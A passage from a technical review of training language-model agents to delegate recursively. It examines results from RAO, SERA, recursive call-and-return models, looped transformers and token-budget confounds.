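On Oolong-Real, the part of Oolong built on transcripts of role-playing games, the recursive agent clearly outscored the flat agent at every length. On inputs of about 175,000 tokens, it scored 0.249 to the flat agent's 0.129. The recursive agent's overall score of 0.320 is not far below the 0.37 of Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, two much larger models from 2025.

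The training conditions put the flat agent at a serious disadvantage on these transcripts. Its training window was too small for even the shortest one, so it learned to search for keywords instead of reading. In testing, its 256,000-token window could hold any of the transcripts, but it had already learned not to read them. The recursive agent also had a reward for careful reading that the flat agent lacked, because the judge that scored subagents marked them as failures if they relied on string matching, even when their answers were right. A flat agent trained with a large enough window would be a fairer comparison.

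On DeepDive, the set of obscure research questions, the recursive agent answered 20 of 50 correctly and the flat agent 12. The gap is about 1.7 standard errors, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The difference in effort is much clearer. On questions that both solved, the recursive agent averaged 121.2 steps and 233 seconds, compared with 5.2 steps and 13 seconds for the flat agent. Only 1.6% of the recursive agent's delegations ran in parallel, because each part of a DeepDive question usually depends on the answer to the part before. Because the recursive agent took 23 times as many steps, it is hard to tell how much of its gain comes from splitting the question and how much from searching longer.

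The step limits also encouraged delegation. In TextCraft-Synth and DeepDive, each instance of the recursive agent could take only 25 steps, while the flat agent could take 20,000 in testing. An instance that needed more than 25 steps had to delegate, much as K2.5's orchestrator did with its limit of 15.

These comparisons change the training and the harness together. Claim B also requires the score of the flat-trained model in the recursive harness, $S(m_1,h_d)$, which Gandhi and colleagues don't report. Their closest test, on Oolong-Real, puts the flat-trained model into a fixed workflow where a chain of workers reads the transcript, each passing a summary to the next. It scored 0.203, no better than the flat agent in the main comparison. But that workflow sets the splits in advance, so the test doesn't measure how well the flat-trained model would delegate if it could choose.

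### Which parts of the method matter

Gandhi and colleagues tested the design by training four versions for 100 updates on medium TextCraft-Synth tasks. In two versions, every subagent received the root's reward instead of a reward for its own subtask.

| Reward for subagents | With depth weights | Without depth weights |
|---|---|---|
| Own subtask | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Root's result | 0.79 | 0.61 |

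The depth weights added 14 to 18 points, and the separate rewards added 10 to 14. The comparison stops at 100 updates, so the versions that did worse might have caught up with more training. The ablations don't include a version that updates only the root, which would show whether training the subagents is worthwhile.

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that RAO teaches agents how deeply to delegate. In TextCraft-Synth, successful runs went deeper as tasks got harder, and on hard tasks they exceeded the training limit of 6. This is good evidence that the model could extend a pattern, but weaker evidence that it could judge how deeply to delegate, because the game's recipe tool gives the depth of each item's crafting tree and the description of the delegation function suggests a budget of 8 to 10 steps per level. On Oolong-Real, nearly all successful runs stopped at depth 1. The prompt there has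 the model split anything longer than 32,000 characters into chunks of about that size and read anything shorter directly, so an agent that followed the prompt would also have stopped at depth 1.

On DeepDive, the runs that solved questions the flat agent had missed reached an average maximum depth of 4, the limit. Almost nothing ran in parallel, so these trees were probably more like chains, with each agent passing part of the question to the next and waiting. Delegating may have worked mainly because each new instance had a fresh context and another 25 steps.

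RAO's advantage was not always steady or lasting. Around updates 40 to 80 on Oolong-Real, the recursive agent printed the whole transcript into the root's context and ran out of space, before it returned to splitting the task. On the easier task of finding one relevant email in an inbox, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with RAO led early, but the flat agent caught up.

### A delegation bonus of zero

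Gandhi and colleagues used the bonus only on Oolong-Real. They set $\lambda$ to zero on TextCraft-Synth, because the model could already solve at least a few tasks with some recursion before training, and also on DeepDive. At first sight this supports claim A, since a 4-billion-parameter model with no known training in delegation already delegated well enough to improve with ordinary rewards.

However, the training setup strongly encouraged delegation. The TextCraft-Synth prompt describes delegating the intermediate ingredients as "highly recommended", and the DeepDive prompt encourages the model to make effective use of subagents. On DeepDive, the judge also marked a subtask as failed if the agent had only forwarded its question to a subagent, even when the answer was correct, so the reward depended on the quality of delegation although the formal bonus was zero.

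Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, tested the same 4-billion-parameter model with and without a way to delegate, before any such training. Delegation raised its overall success on TextCraft-Synth from 23.1% to 26.4%, but the effect varied with difficulty. Success rose from 13.8% to 26.8% on medium tasks and fell from 79.4% to 74.2% on easy ones. The model solved almost none of the hard tasks either way.

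The earlier formula for outcome rewards predicts that training will strengthen delegation here, because the model sometimes delegates and delegation helps on the medium tasks it trains on. RAO raised success on hard tasks to 70.3% in Lyu and colleagues' own runs. For claim A, this means the model had a usable beginning of the skill before RAO but was far from having learned it. Most of the performance came from training that involved delegation.

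### Teaching a model to grade its subtasks

A yes-or-no score for each subtask can't distinguish a clean solution from a barely adequate one, or show whether the subtask was worth creating. Running a separate judge on every node also takes a lot of compute. Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents (SERA), a method Lyu and colleagues published in October 2026, has the model do most of the grading itself.

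When a parent delegates a subtask, it also writes a rubric, a short list of success criteria with weights that add up to 1. It has to do so before the subagent starts, so that it can't fit the criteria to the result. Afterwards, another call to the same model grades the work on each criterion. The score for a subtask is

$$s = g\sum_j w_j c_j,$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, $c_j$ is its grade between 0 and 1, and $g$ is 1 if the subagent completed the subtask and 0 if it did not. Suppose the subtask is to prepare a carrot for a recipe, with a weight of 0.3 for fetching it, 0.3 for chopping it and 0.4 for roasting it. A subagent that reports the job done but fried the carrot would score 0.6, assuming the grader still counts the subtask as completed.

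A model that writes and applies its own rubrics could learn to write generous ones. Lyu and colleagues therefore train rubric writing separately. They copy the state of the game at the moment of delegation, run the same subtask eight times, and have a program or an outside judge label each attempt as a success or failure. For every success $i$ and failure $j$, the model's penalty is

$$\max(0,\ \delta - s_i + s_j),$$

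which is zero only if the rubric scores the success higher by a margin of at least $\delta$. With a margin of 0.2, a rubric that gives a success 0.6 and a failure 0.7 has a penalty of 0.3. Generosity doesn't help, since raising both scores equally leaves the penalty unchanged.

Training also rewards the split itself. If the whole run succeeds, the reward for each delegation is the fraction of the tree's leaves (the agents without subagents) that lie below it. If the run fails, the reward is zero. A delegation that leads to 6 of 10 leaves in a successful run therefore gets 0.6. This is meant to reward delegations that carry a large part of the work, but an orchestrator that passes its entire task to one subagent, which then does all the splitting, gets the full 1.0 for that useless step. To prevent this, the formula would have to subtract something for the overlap between a task and its subtask.

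Training alternates among the three goals. Of every 20 updates, 16 train task execution, 2 train the splitting and 2 train the rubrics. Besides TextCraft-Synth, Lyu and colleagues tested SERA on TextWorld-Sync, a cooking game in which several agents share one kitchen. One agent may need a door opened before it can start, and two may need the same knife. The table gives average success over three training runs. For the flat agents, it gives the result from the better of two algorithms.

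| Method | TextCraft-Synth | TextWorld-Sync |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, flat | 23.1% | 13.0% |
| Untrained, able to delegate | 26.4% | 16.8% |
| Flat, reinforcement learning | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| RAO | 68.9% | 51.9% |
| Rubric scores, no rubric training | 72.3% | 51.1% |
| Rubric scores with rubric training | 74.8% | 60.3% |
| Full SERA | 74.3% | 65.1% |

This is a test of RAO by an independent group, with three training runs instead of one. In the same kind of harness, recursive training raised the model's score by 43 points on one benchmark and 35 on the other. Lyu and colleagues conclude that models need explicit training to delegate. That seems right for a model of this size, at least compared with no training at all. As in the original RAO experiments, though, nobody tested the flat-trained model in the recursive harness. Flat training tripled the score on TextWorld-Sync, and some of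 that skill might have carried over to the recursive harness.

The flat agents may also have had too few steps to complete the hard crafting tasks. The settings give each agent 20 steps, while Gandhi and colleagues' flat agent needed about 250 for the hard tasks it solved. If the 20-step limit applied to the flat agents too, their score of 0% on hard crafting tasks was inevitable.

Most of SERA's gain over RAO comes from training the rubrics, which mainly improves how the model assesses finished work rather than how it splits the work. On TextCraft-Synth, the trained model's rubrics led to slightly higher success (74.8%) than rubrics that the much larger Kimi model wrote and applied (73.1%). Rewarding rubrics instead for spreading out the scores, which can still leave them in the wrong order, reduced success to 65.8%.

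The reward for splitting raised success on the hardest TextWorld-Sync tasks from 5.4% to 22.9%, but lowered it on medium ones from 92.6% to 85.0%. It made no real difference on TextCraft-Synth, and it did not help on either benchmark when added to RAO without rubrics. Perhaps the choice of split matters less in crafting because the recipes already determine it, whereas agents in a shared kitchen can get in each other's way.

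SERA needed about a quarter as many calls to an outside judge as RAO on TextWorld-Sync, but it took 24 hours to train, compared with 13 for RAO. Both methods were trained for the same number of updates, so RAO could have made almost twice as many in the time SERA took.

### Branches and organizers

Two earlier methods also train both sides of a delegation. Context-Folding, by Sun and colleagues (2025), lets an agent open a branch of its own trajectory, work there, and return to the main line with only a summary that it wrote. According to Prime Intellect, the branch keeps everything the agent had already read. If the agent has used 20,000 tokens and the branch takes another 30,000, returning with a 500-token summary shrinks its context from 50,000 tokens to 20,500.

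A branch still has the earlier 20,000 tokens in its context, so it needs no briefing, unlike a subagent, and the agent can't spoil a subtask by describing it badly. Those tokens also leave the branch less room. Context-Folding trains an agent to decide what to set apart and what to keep, but it requires less of the skill orchestrators need to write subtasks that a subagent can carry out without the context.

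In AsyncThink (Chi and colleagues, 2025), an organizer gives parts of a problem to workers that can run at the same time. Gandhi and colleagues note that it trains the organizer and workers by reinforcement learning but covers narrow domains, such as Countdown and mathematical reasoning. Both methods stay at depth 1, so they are closer to training for delegation than to training for recursion in the strict sense.

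### How far the training carries over

All the RAO and SERA results come from small models. Gandhi and colleagues trained models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and Lyu and colleagues trained only one, with 4 billion. A large model might gain less than a small one from a fresh context and a simpler subtask, and a frontier model may already delegate much better before training. These experiments don't show whether the gains would shrink or grow at a larger scale.

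Gandhi and colleagues also trained a separate agent for each benchmark, so they can't tell whether an agent that learned to delegate in a crafting game would do so in web research. In their follow-up to the RLM paper, Zhang and colleagues tested transfer more directly, though at depth 1. They trained Qwen3-30B with reinforcement learning in the RLM harness, using only the root's turns, as with RLM-Qwen3-8B. On Oolong, the subagents' labels were about as accurate on new tasks as on the training tasks, so training only on the root's turns seems to be enough for simple labelling.

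Agents trained on short inputs kept most of their performance on inputs up to 64 times as long. The underlying model without a harness often earned more reward than the RLM during training but did much worse on the long versions. Zhang and colleagues' explanation resembles the one for hard crafting tasks. For the root, a loop over 64 slices is nearly the same as a loop over 8, and each subagent still gets a slice of a size seen in training, so no call has to handle anything new.

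Agents did not always need sub-calls to generalize well. On tasks that a program can solve, such as following links in a graph, an agent also generalized well when it had the input in a variable but could not call a model. Sub-calls mattered when the task required understanding each item, as in Oolong. Training in delegation was not enough by itself. Zhang and colleagues also trained Pi, a coding agent that requests subagents one at a time, and updated both its root and its subagents. On short inputs, it learned habits that failed on longer ones, such as reading a fixed part of the file or writing out long lists by hand.

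Zhang and colleagues then trained agents in one domain and tested them in another. In one pair of tasks, the agent practised sorting general-knowledge questions and was tested on classifying spam in a list four times as long. In another, it learned to rank documents by similarity of writing style and then ranked mathematics problems. The RLM transferred best in all three pairs. This is encouraging, but the same split works for both tasks in each pair they chose, so the agents reused a strategy on new material and didn't have to find a new one.

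Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their tests, where subtasks mostly resemble smaller versions of the parent task. An ingredient of a crafted item is another item to craft, and a piece of a transcript is a shorter transcript. An agent can do well in such settings by just calling itself on each part. Adding a feature to a program instead requires different kinds of subtasks, such as finding the relevant code, writing the change and working out why a test fails. An agent has to decide which kinds it needs and in what order, and these experiments barely test that ability.

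### Open environments for recursive training

Other researchers can now run similar experiments using the training setup in the RLM's code repository, *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)*. The setup includes Oolong as a worked example, and users can add a new task by writing a small environment for it. The setup builds on open training software from Prime Intellect, which also offers several RLM environments. The repository includes no results from this setup.

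In January 2026, Prime Intellect announced that it would scale up reinforcement learning in the RLM harness. The company says on a page from Intel Capital, an investor, that it has been doing so "over the last months", again without figures. It released a new recursive harness in August. According to the launch post, *Prime Agent*, nobody had yet trained a model around that harness or its core features. Prime Intellect expects "huge performance gains" from such training because it still notices friction when current models use the harness. The company has yet to publish results that would test this forecast.

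Results from models without recursive training make the forecast less certain. *Prime Agent*, the accompanying technical report (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared the new harness with those developers built for their own models. On Oolong, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.900 in Prime Agent and 0.920 in Claude Code. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.940 in Prime Agent and 0.900 in OpenAI's Codex (the launch post gives 0.500 for Codex, without explaining the difference). Frontier models can evidently use a recursive harness about as well as their native one without specific practice, so training would have to improve on a fairly high starting point.

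Familiarity seems to affect how models use the harness. In an open-ended research task, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote about six times as many side experiments per training run in Prime Agent as in Claude Code. Karten and colleagues suggest this is because DeepSeek's own harness has a similar way to run code, which the model had probably trained with. The final results differed little between harnesses, so the extra experiments did not clearly help.

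## Recursion built into how the model reads its context

In RAO and the RLM, a harness adds recursion to an ordinary model that reads its whole trajectory. Claim B also covers designs in which recursion determines what the model reads before it writes each token. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, define such a model, prove what it could compute in principle, and train two small versions. A follow-up paper from September 2026 examines whether a model also learns better when it can't see the rest of the computation.

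### Calls, returns and frames

The model has four reserved tokens, which mark the start and end of a call and of a return. It works on a stack of separate texts, or frames, and reads only the top one. When it completes a call, the harness removes the call from the current frame, pauses that frame, and puts a new frame containing only the call's text on top. When the model completes a return, the harness deletes the top frame and adds the returned text to the frame below. A return from the bottom frame is the final answer.

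The table follows a model that has to double the square of 3. For simplicity, each entry in the second column counts as one token.

| Token | The model writes | What it can read next |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | double(square(3)) |
| 1 | start of call | double(square(3)), start of call |
| 2 | square | double(square(3)), start of call, square |
| 3 | 3 | double(square(3)), start of call, square, 3 |
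| 4 | end of call | square, 3 |
| 5 | 3×3 | square, 3, 3×3 |
| 6 | start of return | square, 3, 3×3, start of return |
| 7 | 9 | square, 3, 3×3, start of return, 9 |
| 8 | end of return | double(square(3)), 9 |
| 9 | start of return | double(square(3)), 9, start of return |
| 10 | 18 | double(square(3)), 9, start of return, 18 |
| 11 | end of return | – (the answer is 18) |

After token 8, the parent frame contains the 9 but not the question it answers or the working that produced it. An ordinary model could still read all the earlier tokens. Two variants show the model a little more. In one, the parent frame keeps the question, and in the other, every frame begins with the original problem.

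### The theorem

Any problem that a computer can solve has a recursive solution in which each frame holds the input plus intermediate work that grows only with the logarithm of the computation's length. A single growing sequence would need exponentially more room for the same long computation.

To state this exactly, let $n$ be the length of the input and $\mathsf{TIME}(T)$ the set of yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in $T$ steps. Let $\mathsf{RM}(S,D)$ be the set that a recursive model can solve with frames of at most $S$ tokens and a stack of at most $D$ frames. For any $S(n) \ge n$, Yang and colleagues prove that

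$$\mathsf{TIME}(2^{O(S(n))}) \subseteq \mathsf{RM}(O(S(n)),\infty).$$

A model that never makes a call has a single frame, and for that case

$$\mathsf{RM}(O(S(n)),1) \subseteq \mathsf{TIME}(\tilde{O}(S(n)^2)),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. A sequence of $S$ tokens can therefore carry out at most about $S^2$ steps. If we ignore constants, a computation of a trillion steps needs a sequence of at least a million tokens. A recursive model needs room for the input and a small multiple of 40 tokens, because 40 binary digits are enough to number a trillion steps.

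The proof reduces any computation to recursive queries about its earlier steps. To find the machine's state after step $t$, a frame queries the state after step $t-1$ and the symbol the machine was reading then, and uses the two answers to look up the next state. The frame has to hold only the input, $t$, a position in the machine's memory and a few short answers.

Compaction, which Yang and colleagues call summarization, can also keep a single sequence short. They prove that no method confined to one sequence can solve problems outside $\mathsf{SPACE}(S(n))$, the problems that need at most about $S(n)$ cells of memory, and that summarization reaches this limit. Recursion to a fixed depth can solve exactly the same problems as summarization. Deep recursion can solve at least as many, but nobody has proved that it can solve more. When frames are polynomial in the length of the input, the question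 is whether the standard problem classes PSPACE and EXPTIME differ. Most complexity theorists believe they do. The paper's abstract says that recursion "strictly surpasses" summarization, which is true only if this belief is correct. Recursion's advantage over a plain growing sequence doesn't depend on it.

Yang and colleagues count the RLM among the shallow methods that are no more powerful than summarization, but they derive this limit by assuming that everything an agent stores fits within the frame size. The RLM's Python session can hold variables of any length, so their result doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' view that depth 1 is expressive enough in that harness.

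### Counting tokens in a small search

Satisfiability problems ask whether some set of yes-or-no choices meets a list of conditions. One of the training examples asks which scientists should join a project:

1. Alice joins or Carol does not.
2. Alice does not join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice does not join or Carol does not.
5. Carol does not join or Eve does not.

A depth-first search starts with Alice joining, then adds Carol, which breaks condition 4. It goes back and leaves Carol out, which breaks condition 2. It then leaves Alice out, but both options for Carol fail again, so the problem has no solution.

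The real traces are wordy, so this example assumes a compact format. Every frame starts with the problem (10 tokens, two for each condition) and one token for each choice made so far. The model then writes one token per condition to mark it as met, open or broken. Each call or return consists of a start token, its contents and an end token.

| Frame | Number of frames | Tokens written in each | Largest size of each |
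|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing chosen | 1 | 14 | 20 |
| Alice chosen | 2 | 16 | 21 |
| Alice and Carol chosen | 4 | 8 | 20 |

The model writes 78 tokens in total. A flat trace holds all of them plus the 10-token problem, which makes 88, while the largest frame holds 21. The difference grows quickly with the size of the search. With 90 conditions of three names each, and a search that must make ten choices on every branch before it finds a contradiction, the flat trace would have about 213,000 tokens and the largest frame 382. One more level of search would roughly double the flat trace and add two tokens to the largest frame.

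This search shows an advantage over a flat trace but not over summarization. A model that erases its history could search just as well, because it only has to keep the current choices and the alternatives it has already tried. Deep recursion should have an advantage when even the path back to the start is too long for the context window. In Go on a large board, for example, a line of play can last exponentially many moves. A recursive model keeps that path in its stack, outside the window.

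### Existence and learning

The theorem guarantees that a suitable decomposition exists, but not that it is sensible. The decomposition in the proof doesn't seem like good planning. It reduces a question about a million-step computation to the same question about one step earlier, so the stack can become roughly a million frames deep.

The recursion can also be extremely slow. Answers computed in one frame aren't saved for others, so the model may compute the same answer many times. By Yang and colleagues' analysis, the number of calls can grow as $4^t$, which is about a trillion calls for twenty steps. Storing each answer the first time would fix this, but the basic model has nowhere to store them. The theorem limits the size of a frame, but not the stack or the running time.

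Yang and colleagues show that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, could follow the procedure if someone set its weights correctly. They assume it never makes a mistake. The theorem doesn't address whether training by gradient descent would find those weights, or whether a model would split a task without demonstrations, which is the question behind claim A.

Many practical tasks may not need the extra power. The condition $S(n) \ge n$ means that every frame has room for the entire input, so the theorem doesn't cover a 1.2-million-token file of text messages that exceeds the context window. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that finding a fact in a long document is mainly a problem of access to the document. The exponential saving also applies only to computations far longer than their input. Someone who spends a month on a software project can usually describe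 its current state in a few pages, and if the work can continue from that description, summarization is enough for the task.

### The experiments on satisfiability and Go

For the satisfiability experiment, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the steps of a classical backtracking algorithm, written as calls and returns. The problems came from an existing benchmark that presents them as short stories. Training used only easy and medium problems, with up to 30 conditions and 15 variables. The hard problems have 31 to 50 conditions.

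| Problems | Recursive model, 3B | GPT-4o | Qwen3-235B | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-Distill-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Medium | 95% | 55.2% | 64.8% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| Hard | 64% | 48.8% | 51.4% | 52.9% | 46.4% |

The recursive model scored 64% on 100 hard problems, about 2.8 standard errors above the 50% expected from random guessing, so some of the procedure probably carried over to longer searches. The drop from 95% to 64% is still large.

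The comparison doesn't show how much recursion contributed, because the recursive model was trained on the steps of a correct algorithm and the other models were only prompted. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the same steps in one sequence, without recursion, might also have beaten the prompted models. The conference abstract of *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* calls those models "frontier LLMs", but they date from 2024 and 2025.

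The latest version of the paper adds a Go experiment that includes the missing baselines. The task is to decide whether the player to move on a 4×4 board can force a win. An exact solver produces a proof for each position. Proving a win requires finding one move that leaves the opponent in a losing position, while proving a loss requires checking every legal move. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a transformer with 3.18 million parameters from scratch on 80,000 positions, using the same proofs in a different format for each copy. The first copy read the proof as a flat chain of thought. The second used PENCIL, an earlier method that stays in one sequence but replaces each finished part of the proof with its result. The third, recursive copy read only the current frame.

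| Measure | Flat | PENCIL | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof right, similar positions | 73.4% | 71.0% | 91.8% |
| Whole proof right, longer proofs | 1.0% | 5.6% | 38.5% |
| Final answer right | 96.9% | 96.5% | 99.2% |
| Final answer right, with a valid proof | 81.6% | 90.6% | 96.9% |
| Most tokens in view at once | 16,356 | 595 | 54 |

The third and fourth rows come from 256 positions similar to those in training. All three models nearly always answered correctly, but the flat model more often did so without a valid proof. With only two possible answers and a tiny board, a model can often answer correctly by using shortcuts.

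The second row uses a model trained on the shortest proofs and tested on the longest. The measure is strict, since one wrong token in a proof thousands of tokens long counts as a failure. If errors were independent and all proofs had the average length, the recursive model's 38.5% would mean about one error per 10,000 tokens, compared with one per 1,500 for the flat model. But the measure is also lenient, because the model is always given the correct earlier tokens, so its mistakes can't cause later ones. Yang and colleagues don't report how often any of the models finds the right answer on its own for the longer proofs.

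PENCIL's result is perhaps the most informative. Because PENCIL already erases finished work, its main disadvantage is that every unfinished parent task stays in its context. That context grows as a proof gets deeper, while a recursive frame stays about the same size. This suggests that hiding parent tasks helps, in addition to hiding completed subtasks.

### Why reading less could help

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to explain this effect in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. Despite the title, they study the call-and-return model, not the RLM harness. They compare a flat learner and a recursive learner that train on the same computations, predict the same tokens, and differ only in what they can read. Let $x$ be the full trace so far and $\Pi(x)$ the part the learner can read. For the flat learner $\Pi(x)=x$, and for the recursive learner $\Pi(x)$ is the active frame.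 They assume that the correct next token depends only on the active frame, so the correct rule is $f(x) = g(\Pi(x))$ for some $g$, where $\Pi$ is the recursive learner's.

On new examples of the same kind as the training data, extra text should do little harm. A flat transformer can work out which calls are still open, ignore everything outside the active frame, and apply the same rule $g$. Yang and colleagues prove that this takes a fixed number of extra layers and at most a constant factor more parameters. For a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with $m$ training examples, the error is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

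$$\frac{L\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{m},$$

where $L$ is the length of the correct rule in bits. Suppose the recursive rule takes 1,000 bits and its flat version 2,000. With 100,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limits are 0.7% and 1.4%. More data shrinks both, so the recursive learner has only a modest advantage.

The argument changes for test examples unlike the training data, because a shorter rule may fit every training example and be wrong elsewhere. The flat learner can use a shortcut of this kind that depends on text outside the active frame. Suppose the shortest rule that fits the flat traces takes 500 bits, while the shortest one that reads only the frame takes 800. If the 500-bit rule produced the right answers when given each training frame alone, it would be a frame-only rule, which contradicts the 800-bit minimum. So it must fail on at least one training subproblem when that subproblem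 appears alone.

A recursive model that has learned the right response to a frame can't make this mistake, because it responds the same way wherever that frame appears, however long or deep the surrounding computation is. Zhang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why RLM agents trained on short inputs also did well on much longer ones.

This theory describes an idealized learner. Neural networks have some bias toward simple rules, but nobody can measure the description length that a real training run is biased toward, so the evidence that the effect exists has to come from the experiments.

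### Longer traces and planted shortcuts

Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers with about 10.65 million parameters to evaluate expressions such as add(square(2), double(4)), with whole-number results reduced to their last digit. Some functions call themselves, so a short expression can produce a long trace.

When training and test expressions came from the same source, the results fit the theory well. The recursive model needed fewer examples to become accurate, and the flat model caught up as the training set grew.

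They then trained both models only on traces of up to 595 tokens and tested them on longer ones.

| Length relative to the training limit | Flat | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1–1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25–1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 2–2.5 times | 10.6% | 98.6% |
| 3–5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

The flat model's accuracy quickly fell to about the level of guessing a digit. In a separate test with calls nested more deeply than in training, its accuracy declined more steadily, while the recursive model stayed accurate.

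The collapse might instead come from how the models encode position. Both used learned absolute position embeddings, which give each position its own trained vector. The flat model had little or no training on positions past the length limit, so it could fail on longer traces even if it had learned the right rule. The recursive model avoids this problem because position numbering restarts in each frame, and no training frame was longer than 115 tokens. Repeating the test with another position encoding would show how much of the gap remains. In the Go experiment, which used a relative encoding, the flat model also did very badly on longer proofs, although the measure was stricter.

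The tests with planted shortcuts are better evidence, because they leave the mix of subexpressions largely unchanged. In one of them, an inner calculation returns a digit $z$. The outer expression squares $z$ twice and adds a second number, chosen in training so that the final answer always equals $z$. If $z = 3$, squaring gives 9 and then 81, which becomes 1, and the second number is 2. A flat model's trace still contains the 3, so the model can learn to copy it. The recursive model's outer frame contains only the 1 and the 2, so the model has to add them. At test time, the second number is arbitrary. If it is 7, the right answer is 8, but copying gives 3.

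| Shortcut available in training | Flat, accuracy | Flat, followed shortcut | Recursive, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy an inner result | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Copy a hidden number | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Add the first three inner results | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Add the last three inner results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
| Add the positions of inner zeros | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Check if the answer's position is odd or even | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

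The flat model was nearly perfect on examples that still contained the shortcut. Its errors here mostly match the shortcut's predictions, which shows that it had learned the shortcut instead of the calculation. The recursive model did worse on the first two tests than on the others, but not nearly as badly as the flat model.

### When the advantage disappears

Yang and colleagues' guarantee covers only frames like those in training, so a new kind of subproblem, or a familiar one that is much longer, can still cause errors. On traces more than five times the training limit, excluding expressions with a frame longer than any in training raised the recursive model's accuracy from 76.4% to 85.0%. Longer frames therefore explain some, but not all, of the model's decline.

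Yang and colleagues also tried versions of the copying test in which the outer frame held a number that uniquely identified $z$, so the recursive model could learn the same shortcut as the flat model. In other versions, the frame didn't contain enough information to determine which of several results to return, so the recursive model could fail even without a shortcut. They left both types out of the table, which is reasonable for a test of hidden text, but it means the table shows recursion under favorable conditions.

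The second problem is likely to be common outside arithmetic. The value of square(3) is the same wherever it appears, while the right change to a large program often depends on earlier decisions. Hiding context helps when the orchestrator writes a complete description of the subtask. These experiments don't test that skill much, because each expression's structure determines the calls and every training trace shows them.

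For claim B, the Go and arithmetic results are unusually clean evidence that isolated contexts can help a model learn, because the recursive and flat models were trained on the same material and were nearly the same size. But the models are tiny, and they imitated a decomposition that a program had already produced.

### Loops in hidden states

"Recursive" also has a different meaning in research on model architecture. A looped transformer passes its hidden state, the numbers that represent the text inside the network, through the same layers several times. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) describes this as a way to give a model more computation without more parameters. The model doesn't write a subtask, start a new context or return an answer to a parent.

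The Tiny Recursive Model, by Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, is a small and well-known example. It keeps the question `x`, a current answer `y` and a hidden scratchpad `z`, and improves the last two in a loop:

```
for attempt in range(16):
    for cycle in range(3):
        for i in range(6):
            z = net(x, y, z)
        y = net(y, z)
```

On a Sudoku, `y` is a complete attempt at the grid from the start, and each pass is meant to improve it. The full loop applies the same two-layer network 336 times. A decomposition would instead solve parts of the grid separately and combine the results.

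The method solved 87% of a set of very hard Sudokus after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report from the organization behind the ARC-AGI tests of abstract visual reasoning, lists it at 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, those scores were higher than those of most large language models at the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

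In both the Tiny Recursive Model and its predecessor, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the benefit seems to come from repeated revision rather than a hierarchy of tasks. The earlier model has a fast network and a slow one, which sounds like a division of work between levels, and *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) gives its ARC-AGI-1 score as 40.3%. An independent analysis that Jolicoeur-Martineau cites found that recursion between the two networks raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%, while training the model to improve its answer over repeated attempts raised it from 19% to 39%. The Tiny Recursive Model then did better with one network in both roles, scoring 87.4% on the Sudokus compared with 82.4% for a version with two.

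Looped language models may not do something new on each pass. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) found that in many of the models they studied, each layer in the loop settles at its own fixed point. The loop then repeats the same cycle of states.

Hidden states can still represent the steps of a solution. In *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) trained a looped model to represent the steps of a written chain of thought in its hidden states, in parallel. At 3 billion parameters, it matched a model that writes out its reasoning, and its thinking phase was 2.5 to 6.9 times as fast. When the researchers translated the hidden states back into words, they recovered the intended steps and sometimes valid alternatives.

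This is closer to decomposition, but it resembles subgoals in a chain of thought more than delegation. The steps came from the training data, and they all share one context. A looped model could in principle also run inside each frame of a call-and-return system, since the loop sets the amount of computation per token and the frames set what the model reads.

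## Whether recursion beats a single agent on the same budget

Recursive agents have often outscored flat ones, but they usually also had more tokens, more steps or richer feedback in training. Claim B depends on how much of the recursive agents' lead remains when both kinds have the same resources.

### Other sources of the gain

The simplest explanation for a multi-agent system beating a single agent is that it uses more tokens. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so the system probably used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic thinks such systems work mainly because they "help spend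 enough tokens to solve the problem". In its analysis of BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance.

The 80% figure and the 90.2% gain come from different tests, so they don't show that tokens produced 80% of the gain. A correlation between tokens and scores also can't show how the single agent would have done with four times as many tokens. It might have wasted them or run out of context window. If only the multi-agent system can make use of a large budget, that is a real advantage, but testing this requires giving the single agent the same budget.

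A larger budget can raise scores a lot. In *APEX-Accounting*, raising the budget from $1 to $5 added 30.4 points to Claude Fable 5's score and 11.2 to GPT-5.6 Sol's. Going from $5 to $50 added another 13 points for Fable 5 but only about 1 for Sol. A comparison that gives one system five times the other's budget could therefore show a large gap even if recursion did nothing.

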